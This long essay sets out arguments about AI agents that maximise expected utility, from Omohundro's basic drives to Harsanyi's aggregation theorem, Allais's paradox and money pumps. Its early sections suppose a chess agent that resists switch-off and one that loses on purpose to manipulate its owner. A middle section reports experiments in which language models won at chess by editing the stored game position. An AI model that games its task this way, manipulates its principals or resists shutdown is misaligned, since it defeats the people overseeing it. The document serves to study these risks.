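Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave people alone. The reply is that an agent can take resources from both the asteroids and the Earth. The Earth would be safe only if the agent would lose more than it gained by also taking the Earth's resources. This reply depends on the agent always being able to use more resources. An agent that wants to win one chess game has no use for an asteroid if the extra computing power wouldn't change its next move.

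Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest two general ways to address this problem. Designers can avoid building powerful agents that maximise a utility function, or they can find one that gives the agent good reasons to treat people well. Building a satisficer, which accepts any plan that meets a threshold, follows the first approach but doesn't reliably prevent resistance. If the chess agent requires at least 100 expected wins, it rejects complying with its owner, which yields 3, and accepts resisting, which yields 200. With a threshold of 2, it accepts both plans, and the utility function doesn't determine which one it picks. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also warn that a satisficer could meet its threshold by building a powerful maximiser.

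### Why an ordinary chess engine does not resist

People have run chess engines for decades without one trying to stop them from closing the program. A typical engine chooses from the legal moves in the current position, often about 30. It looks ahead through sequences of moves and replies and evaluates the positions it reaches. These positions describe the chessboard, not an owner or a power switch, and a faster computer only lets the engine search more of them.

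Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, criticises Omohundro in the blog post *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018). Its main objection is that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of possibilities that its designers defined, so the program cannot pursue that goal by acting outside the game. The post says that replying that the program could have wider options begs the question, since an agent that can act on the whole world will of course find ways to use it. It adds that anyone who teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people should not be surprised if the drone kills its opponent.

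This is correct about ordinary engines, and it fairly answers anyone who thinks a better engine will automatically become dangerous. But Omohundro's example is a robot that can act in the world and reason about what will happen to it. For such a robot, the drone example supports his argument. According to the post, the danger is obvious once the robot has wider options, and Omohundro complains that designers overlook it. Omohundro (2008) says that without special precautions, a chess robot will copy itself to other machines even though nobody programmed it to.

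The remaining disagreement is about how a system acquires wider options. Omohundro expects systems to improve themselves until they behave like rational economic agents. An engine that can only choose legal moves has no move that rewrites its own code, so it can't start this process unless somebody gives it that ability. People have reasons to give programs more access, because a program that can use a computer is more useful than one that can only play chess.

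Restricting an agent to legal moves is not a complete safeguard, because moves can affect the people who see them. Suppose an agent can only play chess, but its utility is the total number of games it wins, and it has an accurate model of its owner. She will give up chess for good if she loses three games in a row, but otherwise she will play 1,500 games. The agent would get only three wins if it always won, but 1,000 if it deliberately lost every third game, so it does better by managing its owner, using only legal moves. An ordinary engine would never do this, because it has no model of her and its utility depends only on the present game.

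So the argument for resisting switch-off requires three things in the agent:

- a utility function that gives weight to events after the moment of switch-off
- some action that can affect whether the switch-off happens
- a model of the world that includes the switch-off and the effects of that action

An ordinary engine lacks the last two. The agent that scored only the present game lost the first when the game ended, but had all three until then.

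Omohundro reports that critics have also accused him of projecting human motives onto machines and claimed that his argument applies only to evolved, emotional or logic-based systems. His language encourages the first objection, since he compares the robot to a paranoid sociopath obsessed with chess. But the calculation doesn't depend on human motives. It compares 200 with 3, and the result is the same for a system with no feelings about being switched off. Others object that nobody can predict what a superintelligent system would do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that someone playing a much stronger chess program can't predict its moves but can confidently predict that it will win.

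### Language models that tampered with the game

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published experiments in which language models were told to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game, so they could do more than play legal moves. Unprompted, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in about 37 per cent of its runs, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 11 per cent. In about 6 per cent of its runs, o1-preview won by changing the stored position to one that was hopeless for Stockfish, which then resigned.

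Results varied among the models, all of which are now old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tampered only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini did not tamper on their own in the first round of tests, but a later version of the study found that o3 often did.

The experiments resolve one part of the Utrecht objection. A system tasked with winning at chess sometimes acted outside the game when it had the means, though nobody had given it the goal of tampering. The other part of the objection still holds, because the researchers supplied those means.

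These results do not show that the models were maximising expected utility. Suppose o1-preview's utility had depended only on winning. It had almost no chance of beating Stockfish by legal moves, while roughly one in six of its attempts to tamper succeeded (6 out of 37). A maximiser that knew these figures would have tampered in every run, but o1-preview did not try to in nearly two thirds of them. Perhaps it assigned cheating negative utility, or didn't think of it in most runs, but with enough freedom to choose the utilities and beliefs, one could explain any rate of tampering.

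The effect of the hint is equally hard to interpret. A maximiser might well change its choice when told that normal play won't work, because this is evidence about which actions lead to a win. But a model that simply does what its instructions seem to suggest would change its choice too. The models could also have been repeating a pattern from their training, which includes many texts about computer security puzzles where the point is to get round the rules.

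The experiments also did not test self-preservation, since the models had only one game to win and nobody threatened to switch them off during it. To test for expected-utility maximisation, researchers would have to vary the chance that tampering succeeds and the value of winning, then check whether the models switch between playing and tampering at the points the formula predicts.

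## Wealth-seeking, short-sighted and altruistic agents

The chess agent wanted money to help it win more games. Other agents could want money for its own sake, or on somebody else's behalf. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro said that a wealth-seeking agent would devote its resources to earning money, while an altruistic one would use them to try to create world peace. He gave the American corporation, which has a mandate to maximise profit, as an existing example of something like a wealth-seeking agent.

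Wealth-seeking agents are often called greedy. A talk summary from Self-Aware Systems lists "greedy" as one of six classes of bad goals, along with "destructive" and "sadistic". It describes agents with the more destructive goals as particularly hard to negotiate with, because apart from survival they want only destruction. A greedy agent should be easier to bargain with, since others can offer it something it wants.

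In computer science, a "greedy" algorithm takes whichever step looks best immediately, without considering what follows. Suppose it has to pay 6 with as few coins as possible, and the coins are worth 1, 3 and 4. It takes a 4 and then two 1s, although two 3s would use fewer coins. This sense of "greedy" is separate from wanting wealth, since a greedy algorithm can serve a generous goal and an agent that wants wealth for itself can plan decades ahead.

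Short-sighted behaviour can come from the search or from the utility function. The agent that looked only one step ahead at the two doors would have bought the signal if it had had more computing time, but an agent whose utility function gives no weight to tomorrow would make the same choice however far ahead it searched.

### One decision, four utility functions

Suppose an agent has 100 units of wealth and another person has none. The agent can keep the money, give half of it to the other person, or stake it all on a gamble that has an even chance of paying 260 or nothing in the next period. The four agents in the table have the same options and beliefs. The short-sighted agent scores its wealth at the end of this period, and the others score wealth at the end of the next.

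| Agent | What it scores | Keep | Gamble | Split | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth-seeker | Its own wealth | 100 | 130 | 50 | Gamble |
| Short-sighted agent | Its own wealth this period | 100 | 0 | 50 | Keep |
| Altruist A | The sum of the square roots of both people's wealth | 10 | 8.06 | 14.14 | Split |
| Altruist B | The sum of both people's wealth | 100 | 130 | 100 | Gamble |

The short-sighted agent considers gambling as bad as throwing the money away, because it hands over its stake now and any prize comes too late to count. It would also turn down an even chance of a million. If the gamble paid at once, this agent would score it at 130 and take it, while altruist A would still split.

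Altruist B makes the same choice as the wealth-seeker. Altruist B gives both people's wealth equal weight and doesn't care which of them has the money, so it gains nothing by splitting it. Altruist A splits the money because its utility function is concave, so a person's first 50 units add more to total utility than the next 50.

### What "altruistic" leaves open

Altruist A counts the other person's interests as much as its own. If it gave them a weight of *w* instead, splitting would be worth 7.07 × (1 + *w*), and it would keep the money whenever *w* was below about 0.41. With a weight of 0.3, it would keep everything even though it cares about the other person, but it would give about 8 units if it could choose any amount.

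A designer who decides only that the agent should weigh everyone equally has not determined whether it will give the money away or bet it, because that also depends on the curve relating each person's wealth to its contribution to the total. Suppose wealth *x* contributes *x*ʳ, so that altruist A has an *r* of 0.5 and altruist B an *r* of 1. Splitting is the best of the three options when *r* is below about 0.84, and gambling is best above that. If the agent can also share its winnings equally, the threshold falls to about 0.73, because a win would then benefit both people.

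The time span an agent considers can also change its choice. Suppose the agent can lock the 100 units away for one period and get back 200 for certain. Altruist A would do this and then split the 200, for a score of 20 instead of 14.14. If it counted only the current period, it would split the 100 immediately.

An altruist may therefore gather resources for the same reason as the chess agent. If it could double its money every period and counted only what people had at the end of the tenth period, it would keep everything until then, just as the wealth-seeker would. The two would behave differently only when the altruist gave half away. A utility function that also counted what people had in earlier periods would favour giving sooner, since the other person has nothing while the agent waits.

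An altruist may also take resources from people who want to keep them. If one person has 900 units and another has 100, altruist A gives the situation a score of 30 + 10 = 40. Moving 400 units from the richer person to the poorer one raises the score to 44.7. The utility function doesn't distinguish a gift from a theft, so if the designer wants the agent to consider consent, or the fear and conflict that theft causes, she has to include them in the function.

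Omohundro considers the choice of utility function the critical issue. He offers Bhutan as a model because it measures Gross National Happiness instead of Gross National Product. Altruist B maximises the total money of two people, which is like maximising national product. To score happiness instead, the designer would have to find out how the money affects each person.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Altruist A decides for itself how much 50 units are worth to the other person, who may care very little about money. It could use that person's own utility function instead, but it would still need a way to combine different people's utilities. The economist John Harsanyi gave an influential answer in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His aggregation theorem concerns a fixed group of people and an agent that ranks lotteries on behalf of the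 group. It makes three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so a utility function represents them.
- The agent's own preferences between these lotteries also satisfy the axioms.
- If everyone likes one lottery at least as much as another, so does the agent. If, in addition, at least one person strictly prefers it, the agent does too.

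The agent's utility for a history must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

U(h) = w₁ × u₁(h) + w₂ × u₂(h) + … + wₙ × uₙ(h) + b

Here uᵢ is person *i*'s utility function, each weight wᵢ is positive, and *b* is a constant that doesn't affect any choice. Mongin (1994) states the theorem with a weaker third assumption, that the agent is indifferent whenever everyone else is. The result is still a weighted sum, but a weight can then be zero or, as for a spiteful agent, negative.

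The main step of the proof can be shown with two people, Ann and Ben. The agent must be indifferent between histories whenever both of them are, so its utility can depend only on their two utilities. Take one history with utilities of 1 for Ann and 0 for Ben, a second with 0 and 1, and a third with ½ each. A coin toss between the two unequal histories gives each person an expected utility of ½, so both are indifferent between the toss and the equal history. The agent must therefore be indifferent too, and since it maximises expected utility, its utility for the equal history must be the average of its utilities for the unequal ones. The same argument applies to other histories and other odds, and only a weighted sum of their utilities plus a constant always averages in this way.

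The theorem limits how a designer can combine a preference for equality with a preference for risk. She might square altruist A's total to get an agent that divides money equally but gambles boldly. Squaring doesn't change how the agent ranks guaranteed divisions, but it does make the agent gamble, because splitting 100 units now scores 14.14² = 200, while gambling and then sharing any winnings scores ½ × (2 × √130)² = 260. If Ann and Ben each have a utility equal to the square root of their wealth, the agent is taking a risk that neither of them wants, since both would rather have 50 units for certain (utility 7.07) than an even chance of 130 (expected utility 5.70).

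Harsanyi gave another argument for adding up utilities, which Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, trace to a 1953 paper. He imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being each member of the group, with that member's preferences. If Ann has the original 100 units and Ben has nothing, the observer's expected utility is 5 for keeping, 4.03 for gambling and 7.07 for splitting. Each figure is half of altruist A's score, so the ranking is the same.

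The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but would not let the observer assign probabilities. He thought the observer should choose whatever is best for the worst-off person. He and Harsanyi both favour splitting the 100 units equally, but they disagree if the alternative is to give one person 45 and the other 200. Harsanyi would choose the alternative because it raises the sum of square roots from 14.1 to 20.9, while Rawls would reject it because the worst-off person loses 5 units.

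Mongin and Pivato also report a more basic difficulty. An observer who gives up all her own preferences gives up much of what makes her a particular person, so it becomes unclear whose judgement she is then expressing. A person can imagine some of what it was like to be Cleopatra, but presumably not all of it.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

The aggregation theorem shows that the agent must have weights, but it doesn't determine what they should be. Suppose Ann and Ben both need a painkiller, and there is only one course of it. Each gives death a utility of 0 and full health a utility of 1. The drug would raise Ann's utility from 0.7 to 1 and Ben's from 0.9 to 1. With equal weights, the agent treats Ann. If a unit on Ben's scale matters four times as much as a unit on Ann's, his gain counts as 0.4 against her 0.3, and the agent treats Ben. Their choices between gambles are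 consistent with either weighting, because the unit on each person's scale is arbitrary.

One way to set the weights is to give every person's scale the same length, from 0 for the worst available outcome to 1 for the best. Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing a restaurant. Ann slightly prefers Thai food to Italian, but eating at the Thai restaurant would put Ben in hospital with an allergic reaction. If these are the only outcomes, each restaurant gets a total of 1, so the agent is indifferent between mildly disappointing Ann and putting Ben in hospital. The designer can reduce the problem by including much better and much worse outcomes on both scales, which would shrink Ann's preference for Thai food to a small fraction of her scale.

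Many economists reject comparisons like these. Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, and notes that economists need them to study equality and the distribution of income. He draws on the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest increase a person can notice. If these increments are equally valuable for everyone, they provide a common unit. A drug that improved Ann's life by five increments would then do more good than one that improved Ben's by three.

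The philosopher John Broome has suggested that the theorem itself shows how to make the comparison. As Nebel explains in a forum comment, on Broome's view deciding whether Ann's benefit counts for more than Ben's is also deciding whose benefit is greater, so the weights follow from judgements about whom to help. A designer could then use her firm judgements about some patients to set weights for others, but not if she has no idea how to compare any of Ann's benefits with any of Ben's.

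### Does the sum measure well-being?

Harsanyi believed that his theorems gave a new foundation to utilitarianism, which in its textbook form assesses outcomes by people's total well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount that the theorems were first acclaimed as pathbreaking, but that the economist Amartya Sen later criticised them as hardly relevant to social ethics. John Weymark developed Sen's criticism in 1991 in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*.

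They object that a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility comes from a person's choices between gambles and may not measure how well her life is going. Suppose Ann's well-being is proportional to her wealth, but she dislikes risk and chooses gambles to maximise the expected square root of her wealth. If the same is true of Ben, then by the theorem, the agent should add up square roots of well-being. It will then prefer to give an extra unit of well-being to whoever is worse off, whereas a utilitarian would be indifferent about who gets it.

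Harsanyi thought Sen was only refusing to call the utilities by their proper name, and described this as a "camouflage operation". Greaves defends him in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. People can often say that one life is better than another, but it is much less clear what makes one improvement exactly twice as large as another. She argues that before decision theory, the word "well-being" did not refer to any one precise scale. Harsanyi's method supplied a precise scale, and there was no earlier one it could misrepresent. She accepts, however, that he proved at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, because the theorem doesn't show that everyone's well-being has equal weight.

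Calling the dispute verbal doesn't settle what a designer should do. She could measure well-being with a questionnaire and tell the agent to add up the answers. If people are more cautious with their own lives than these answers imply, the agent will sometimes impose a gamble that nobody wants, like the agent with the squared total. If she uses people's choices between gambles instead, she avoids this, but their attitudes to risk will affect how the agent divides things between them.

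### When people disagree about the facts

The theorem takes the probabilities of the lotteries as given, so everyone uses the same ones. Mongin and Pivato emphasise that it does not extend well to cases where people have their own subjective probabilities.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have 100 units, and their utilities are again the square roots of their wealth. Ann is 90 per cent sure that a certain horse will win a race, while Ben is 90 per cent sure that it will lose. They want to bet 50 units on it, because each expects a utility of 0.9 × √150 + 0.1 × √50 = 11.7 from betting, compared with 10 from not betting. But whoever wins, one will have 150 units and the other 50, so their utilities will add up to 19.3 instead of 20. An agent that maximises the sum of their utilities would therefore stop the bet, whatever it believes about the horse, even though both of them want to make it.

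The agent has to choose between respecting what everyone wants before the race and producing the better result after it. Economists call these the *ex ante* and *ex post* criteria. Greaves reports that Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont defend the *ex post* criterion by arguing that people have authority over their own tastes, but that their factual beliefs do not deserve the same deference. A designer might still let Ann and Ben bet because she thinks people should be free to make their own mistakes. The agent would then need a utility function that also assigns value to this freedom.

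### Preferences that respond to other people

Harsanyi's theorem treats each person's preferences as fixed in advance, but people often adjust what they want to what others want. Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby (2008), in *Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents*, build this adjustment into artificial agents. In their example, one agent chooses the model of a car and another chooses its colour. The first might prefer a convertible if the second wants red, and a sedan if the second wants green.

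Each agent spreads a total of 1 over its options to show how suitable it finds them. Suppose the colour agent gives 0.6 to red and 0.4 to green. The model agent, choosing between a convertible and a sedan, gives the convertible 0.9 if the colour agent wants red and 0.2 if it wants green. These numbers combine like probabilities, so the convertible gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 and the model agent favours it. If the colour agent gave red only 0.3, the convertible would get 0.41 and the model agent would favour the sedan.

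Archibald and colleagues also require that no agent always has to sacrifice its interests to the group's. They replace maximisation with a search for options that avoid failure for both the individuals and the group, which leaves the agents more room to compromise. A designer who wants to keep expected utility can get part of this effect by including other agents' preferences in the history. The history "convertible, when the colour agent wanted red" can then have a higher utility than "convertible, when it wanted green".

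### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged Harsanyi's theorem with a case about fairness. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine, and Ann and Ben need it equally. Whoever gets it has a utility of 1, and the other has a utility of 0. The agent gives them equal weight and can either hand the dose to Ann or toss a coin for it. The table also includes a gamble in which both get a dose or neither does.

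| Option | Heads (Ann, Ben) | Tails (Ann, Ben) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the dose to Ann | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin for the dose | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin for both or neither | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

Harsanyi's agent is indifferent between all three options. If it is equally good for Ann or Ben to get the medicine, the axioms of expected utility imply that a lottery between these outcomes is exactly as good as either. Diamond thought it was better to toss a coin for the dose than to give it to Ann, because the toss gives Ben a fair chance. He accepted the axioms for a single person's choices but rejected them for choices on behalf of a group.

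The last option shows that fairness can mean equal chances or equal results. Both coin tosses give Ann and Ben equal chances, but only the toss for both or neither guarantees that they end up equal. Someone who cares about equal results will prefer it to tossing a coin for a single dose, while someone who cares only about equal chances will not.

Broome replied that the table's outcomes leave out whether Ben was treated fairly. The agent treats Ben unfairly if it simply picks Ann, but not if he loses a fair toss, because then he had a chance at the medicine. Suppose the unfairness lowers his utility by 0.2. Giving the dose straight to Ann is then worth 0.8 and tossing a coin is worth 1, so an expected-utility maximiser tosses the coin. The agent needs a utility function over whole histories, because the final state doesn't show how Ann came to have the medicine.

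An agent that includes the toss in the history also knows when to stop tossing. The economist Mark Machina described a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her children gets a treat. When one child wins, the other asks her to toss again, since she has just shown that she prefers tossing a coin to choosing between them. If she considered only the chances that remained, she would have to agree after every toss. But she has already given both children a fair chance, so another toss would be unfair to the winner.

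One problem with Broome's reply is that a designer who can describe outcomes in as much detail as she likes can make almost any pattern of choices fit the axioms. Broome accepts this and allows two outcomes to count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. With this restriction the axioms again rule out some patterns of choice, but applying them requires a judgement about which preferences are rational. Another problem is that the usual axioms require preferences between all lotteries over the outcomes, including one in which "Ann wins a fair toss" is certain to happen. That lottery is impossible, because a toss that Ann is certain to win is not fair.

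### Does people's giving fit a utility function?

In 2002, James Andreoni and John Miller tested whether people's generosity is consistent enough for a utility function to describe it. They asked 176 students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous other person. Most students made eight decisions and some made eleven. The number of tokens varied, and so did their value to each person, which changed the price of giving.

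For instance, a student might have 40 tokens, each worth 1 point to her if she keeps it and 3 points to another person if she gives it away. If she cares only about her own payment, she keeps all 40. If she wants the largest total, she gives them all away and the other person gets 120 points. If she wants equal payments, she keeps 30 and gives away 10, so both get 30 points.

Several choices of this kind can be inconsistent with each other, though no single choice is inconsistent by itself. Suppose a student has 60 tokens, each worth 1 point to her and 2 to another person, and she chooses 50 points for herself and 20 for him. She then gets 60 more tokens, each worth 2 points to her and 1 to him, and chooses 20 points for herself and 50 for him. In each case, she could have had the result she chose in the other case, with 15 tokens to spare. No utility function that rises with both people's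 payments can fit both choices.

Only 18 of the 176 students were inconsistent in this way, and most of their violations were small. Allowing for minor slips, Andreoni and Miller counted over 98 per cent of the students as consistent. About 43 per cent fitted one of the three simple patterns exactly. When the researchers assigned everyone to the closest pattern, about 47 per cent were selfish, 30 per cent wanted equal payments, and 22 per cent wanted the largest total.

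Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits ran a more demanding test in 2007, in which each person made 50 decisions on a computer. More decisions give people more chances to contradict themselves, but most participants were still nearly consistent. Their preferences varied widely, and many fell between the simple patterns.

Both experiments used guaranteed payments, so they tested whether people rank options consistently, not whether they maximise expected utility. The altruist that adds square roots and the one that squares the total would make identical choices in these experiments, although they disagree about gambles.

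In 2013, Michelle Brock, Andreas Lange and Erkut Ozbay added risk to the giving game by running several versions in which some payments were lotteries. People who gave more when payments were certain were also more likely to equalise the chances when payments were risky. Participants generally gave less if the recipient's payment was risky. Neither a concern for equal chances nor a concern for equal results could explain the choices by itself, and the researchers concluded that a utility function combining the two might describe the choices best.

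## Whether a rational agent must follow the rule

A designer can build an agent that maximises expected utility without claiming that every rational agent would do the same. That claim rests on theorems about preferences. According to each theorem, any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions, called axioms, ranks gambles exactly as some expected-utility maximiser would. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether a rational agent's preferences must meet the axioms.

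### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms

Let A, B and C be lotteries. A ≻ B means the agent prefers A to B, and A ≽ B means it prefers A or is indifferent. The lottery *p*A + (1 − *p*)C gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) uses the following version of the axioms, where *p* and *q* are strictly between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
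|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | The agent can compare any two lotteries |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | The comparisons form a consistent ranking |
| Continuity | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C for some *p* and *q* | The agent will risk C for a high enough chance of A, but not for a very low one |
| Independence | If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every *p* and C | Mixing the same alternative into both lotteries does not change the preference |

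With a finite number of outcomes, the proof has five steps:

1. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order. Call the best one *b* and the worst one *w*.
2. Independence implies that, of two gambles between *b* and *w*, the agent prefers the one with the larger chance of *b*.
3. Take any outcome *x* between them. As the chance of *b* rises from 0 to 1, the agent goes from preferring *x* to preferring the gamble. Continuity rules out a sudden jump, so at one probability the agent is indifferent. Call that probability U(x).
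4. In any lottery, replace each outcome by the gamble between *b* and *w* that is exactly as good. By independence, the agent is indifferent to the replacement. The result is one gamble in which the chance of *b* is p₁ × U(x₁) + p₂ × U(x₂) + …, which is the lottery's expected utility.
5. Since the agent prefers larger chances of *b*, it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

The third step is the standard gamble that the designer used to score the patient's back pain. The fourth is the assumption that a gamble whose prizes are other gambles is equivalent to a single draw with the same final probabilities. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw would reject this assumption.

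These lotteries come with stated probabilities. Savage started instead from *acts*, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. Breaking a sixth egg into an omelette gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. A cook who would rather bet on the egg being good than on its being rotten, for the same prize, thinks it more likely to be good. Savage's axioms make such comparisons consistent and precise enough to determine a probability for every event, as well as a utility for every outcome. His counterpart of independence is the *sure-thing principle*. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, the preference between them should not depend on what that shared outcome is.

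In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann gave a shorter derivation that combines roulette wheels, whose chances are known, with horse races, whose chances are not. Preferences between roulette bets determine the agent's utilities, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Comparing bets on horses with bets on the wheel then determines the agent's subjective probabilities for the race, as the urn of red balls did for rain.

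Like the urn method, both theorems require a prize that is worth the same in every state. Otherwise an agent's choices do not determine its probabilities. Suppose an agent is indifferent between winning $100 if the first horse wins a two-horse race and winning $100 if the second does. It may think the horses equally likely to win. Or it may give the first horse a probability of only 1/3 and find money twice as valuable if that horse wins, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1.

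### Representation without calculation

The theorems show only that an agent that satisfies the axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. They do not show that the agent calculates expected utilities, or that an agent that contains a utility function must maximise the expectation of that function. Buchak distinguishes this last requirement from the requirement to have preferences that some utility function represents. The axioms are equivalent only to the second requirement.

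Suppose a rescue robot's utility function counts the people it saves. It can save 100 for certain or take an even chance of saving 225 or nobody. The gamble saves 112.5 people on average, but the robot ranks options by the expected *square root* of the number saved. The certain rescue scores 10 and the gamble 7.5, so it saves the 100. Its preferences satisfy all four axioms because they maximise the expected value of a utility function, though not the one the designer wrote. To show that the robot has made a mistake, the designer also needs the premise that her utility function already includes all the caution she wanted.

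### A traveller who goes in circles

Omohundro doubted that axioms alone were enough to predict how machines will behave, because an AI system with a complicated history need not satisfy them. He thought it more convincing to show that breaking an axiom leaves the agent worse off.

In his 2007 talk, Omohundro described a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. These preferences are intransitive. If each trip costs $10, the traveller pays $10 to leave Palo Alto for San Francisco, $10 to go on to Berkeley and $10 to return to Palo Alto. He is back where he started with $30 less, and his preferences give him a reason to set off again, a cycle known as a money pump.

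A traveller who looked ahead might refuse the first trip. But the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), constructs pumps that also work on agents with foresight. Suppose the traveller is in Berkeley and knows that he will get up to three offers:

1. He can pay $10 to stay in Berkeley and receive no more offers.
2. If he declines, he can move to San Francisco for good.
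3. If he declines again, he can move to Palo Alto or stay in Berkeley for nothing.

At the last offer he would choose Palo Alto over Berkeley. Knowing this, he would take San Francisco at the second offer, since he prefers it to Palo Alto. So at the first offer he is choosing between San Francisco and Berkeley with $10 less. If being in Berkeley rather than San Francisco is worth more than $10 to him, he pays, although he could have stayed in Berkeley for free by declining every offer.

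Omohundro also gives a real example of wasted resources, a male bird that took its reflection in his car's shiny bumper for a rival and flew at it every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this weakness because the bird's ancestors had never encountered shiny bumpers. Omohundro expects a self-improving machine to search for and remove its own weaknesses, including ones it has not yet encountered. He concludes that a system without any such weaknesses must behave as an expected-utility maximiser.

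### Allais's choices

The French economist Maurice Allais challenged independence in 1953 with two pairs of gambles. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

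Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, because the chances of winning are almost the same and D's prize is five times as large. No utility function fits both preferences. If A has the higher expected utility, then

U(1m) > 0.10 × U(5m) + 0.89 × U(1m) + 0.01 × U(0)

and subtracting 0.89 × U(1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 × U(1m) > 0.10 × U(5m) + 0.01 × U(0)

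If D has a higher expected utility than C, then

0.10 × U(5m) + 0.90 × U(0) > 0.11 × U(1m) + 0.89 × U(0)

and subtracting 0.89 × U(0) gives the opposite of the previous inequality.

The table shows how this breaks independence. A and B differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and so do C and D, in the same way. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same within each pair, so by independence they should not affect the choice. Savage admitted that he had at first made the popular choices. After arranging the prizes by ticket number, he changed his mind about C and D and said he had corrected an error. Allais thought the popular choices reasonable, because a person may care about the spread of the results as well as their average.

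### From one choice to a sequence

Allais's choices can lead to a loss if the agent makes them in stages. On tickets 1 to 11, the agent chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Suppose it would take the $1 million if these were its only options.

It starts with gamble C and pays $100 to exchange it for D, which it prefers. The organiser then announces whether the ticket is one of the first eleven. If not, the agent wins nothing, as it would have with C. If so, it now has a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, and it pays another $100 to exchange this for a certain million. It would have received the million with C. In every case the agent has the same result as if it had kept C, minus $100 or $200. (If it would rather take the 10-in-11 chance, a similar sequence with A and B has the same effect.)

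Peter Hammond gave a general argument of this kind in 1988. As Buchak describes it, he derived the axioms of expected utility from the assumption that agents value acts only for their consequences, together with some plausible principles about choosing in sequence. His argument relies on treating what remains of a decision as a new decision. On this view, once the agent knows that its ticket is one of the first eleven, the other 89 should no longer matter.

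An agent with Allais's preferences can avoid the loss by looking ahead. It sees that if it paid for D, it would later exchange D for the certain million and end up with C at a higher price, so it keeps C. But it would pay to have the later offer withdrawn, since it prefers D to C even after a fee of $100. It again pays for something it could have had free, because it could have kept D by refusing the later offer.

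In 1990 Edward McClennen defended a different way out: the agent makes a plan and keeps to it. It exchanges C for D and later refuses the certain million because it decided on D at the start, so it never pays twice. Critics object that the agent has to refuse something it would choose if it faced the decision for the first time. A defender can reply that the agent is not facing the decision for the first time, and that its plan was the best one available when it made it. Whether reason requires independence thus depends partly on whether prizes the agent could have won, but didn't, may still influence what it does.

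An expected-utility maximiser never has to choose between its plan and its later preferences. This is convenient for a designer, but it doesn't show that McClennen's agent is irrational.

### Caution without a curved utility function

Buchak has developed a theory that permits Allais's choices. In ordinary expected utility, an agent can be cautious about money only if its utility function curves. Buchak adds a *risk function*, r, which determines how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better than the worst result. If the possible utilities from lowest to highest are u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, the gamble is worth

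u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

where p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, p₃ the probability of getting at least u₃, and so on. If r(p) = p, this equals the expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p². It would value an even chance of 0 or 10 at 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 instead of 5.

Let $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Gamble B has a 0.99 chance of a utility of at least 1 and a 0.10 chance of a utility of 2, so the cautious agent values it at 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.

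| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

The expected-utility maximiser prefers B and D, while the cautious agent, like many people, prefers A and D. Buchak holds that agents may differ in their risk functions just as they differ in their utilities and probabilities, and that expected-utility maximisation is only one permissible way to pursue one's goals.

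The cautious agent would sometimes turn down free information. Before the draw, it prefers the certain million in A. If it learned that its ticket was one of the first eleven, it would value a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million at (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 and choose it over a certain million. Suppose the organiser offers to announce whether the ticket is one of the first eleven before the agent chooses between A and B. The agent foresees that the announcement would lead it to follow plan B, which is worth 0.9901, so it would rather choose A without the announcement. Buchak reports that Peter Wakker argued in 1988 that violating one of the axioms leads an agent to avoid some free information. An expected-utility maximiser that cares only about the prize never has a reason to avoid free information.

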